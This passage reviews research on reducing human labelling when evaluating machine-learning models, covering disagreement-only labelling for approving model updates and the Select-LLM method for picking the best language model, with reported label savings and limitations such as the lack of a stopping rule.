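Balachandran tested disagreement-only labelling on 785 pairs of old and updated models, which classified text, documents or images. The updates included retraining, compression and deliberately harmful changes. In the cases that needed labels, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for uniform labelling. It approved 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. Its intervals missed the true difference in 0.02% of tests, when 5% was permitted. They were therefore probably wider than necessary, and a less cautious version might need fewer labels.

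These pairs favour the method because most updates barely change a model's answers. The typical disagreement rate ranged from under 0.1% to 15%, depending on the type of update. Rival models from different companies may disagree more often, which would reduce the saving. The guarantee also does not cover open-ended text scored by a judge.

Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend the idea to many candidates and to answers that are similar without being identical. Their method, Select-LLM, tracks the probability that each candidate is the best. It selects the question on which the likely winners' outputs differ most, obtains a reference answer, and raises the probabilities of the candidates whose outputs are closest to that answer. Disagreement between two models that are both unlikely to be the best has little effect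 on which question is selected.

In tests on stored outputs from 156 models on 23 datasets, including mathematics, summarisation and translation, Select-LLM needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels to find the best model than the strongest of five other methods on each dataset. On 17 datasets, the strongest competing method also used disagreement, choosing the questions with the least agreement among all the models. The gain over random labelling was therefore at least as large. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) reports a similar best case for questions that arrive one at a time, with up to 72% fewer labels than the strongest competing method.

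The savings for Select-LLM apply at the point where it picked the best model in all 1,000 random subsets of a dataset. A company has only one set of questions and cannot tell when it has reached that point, and Select-LLM has no stopping rule. Stopping too early can mean choosing a much worse model. On the mathematics dataset GSM8K, with enough labels for Select-LLM to find the best model 70% of the time, 5% of its runs chose a model at least 14.4% worse than the best. With the same number of randomly chosen labels, that gap was 2.4%. Select-LLM's larger gap may be due to the test ranking models by their plain average on the chosen questions, which is biased when those questions are unrepresentative. By the time Select-LLM found the best model 80% of the time, its gap had fallen to 2.2%.
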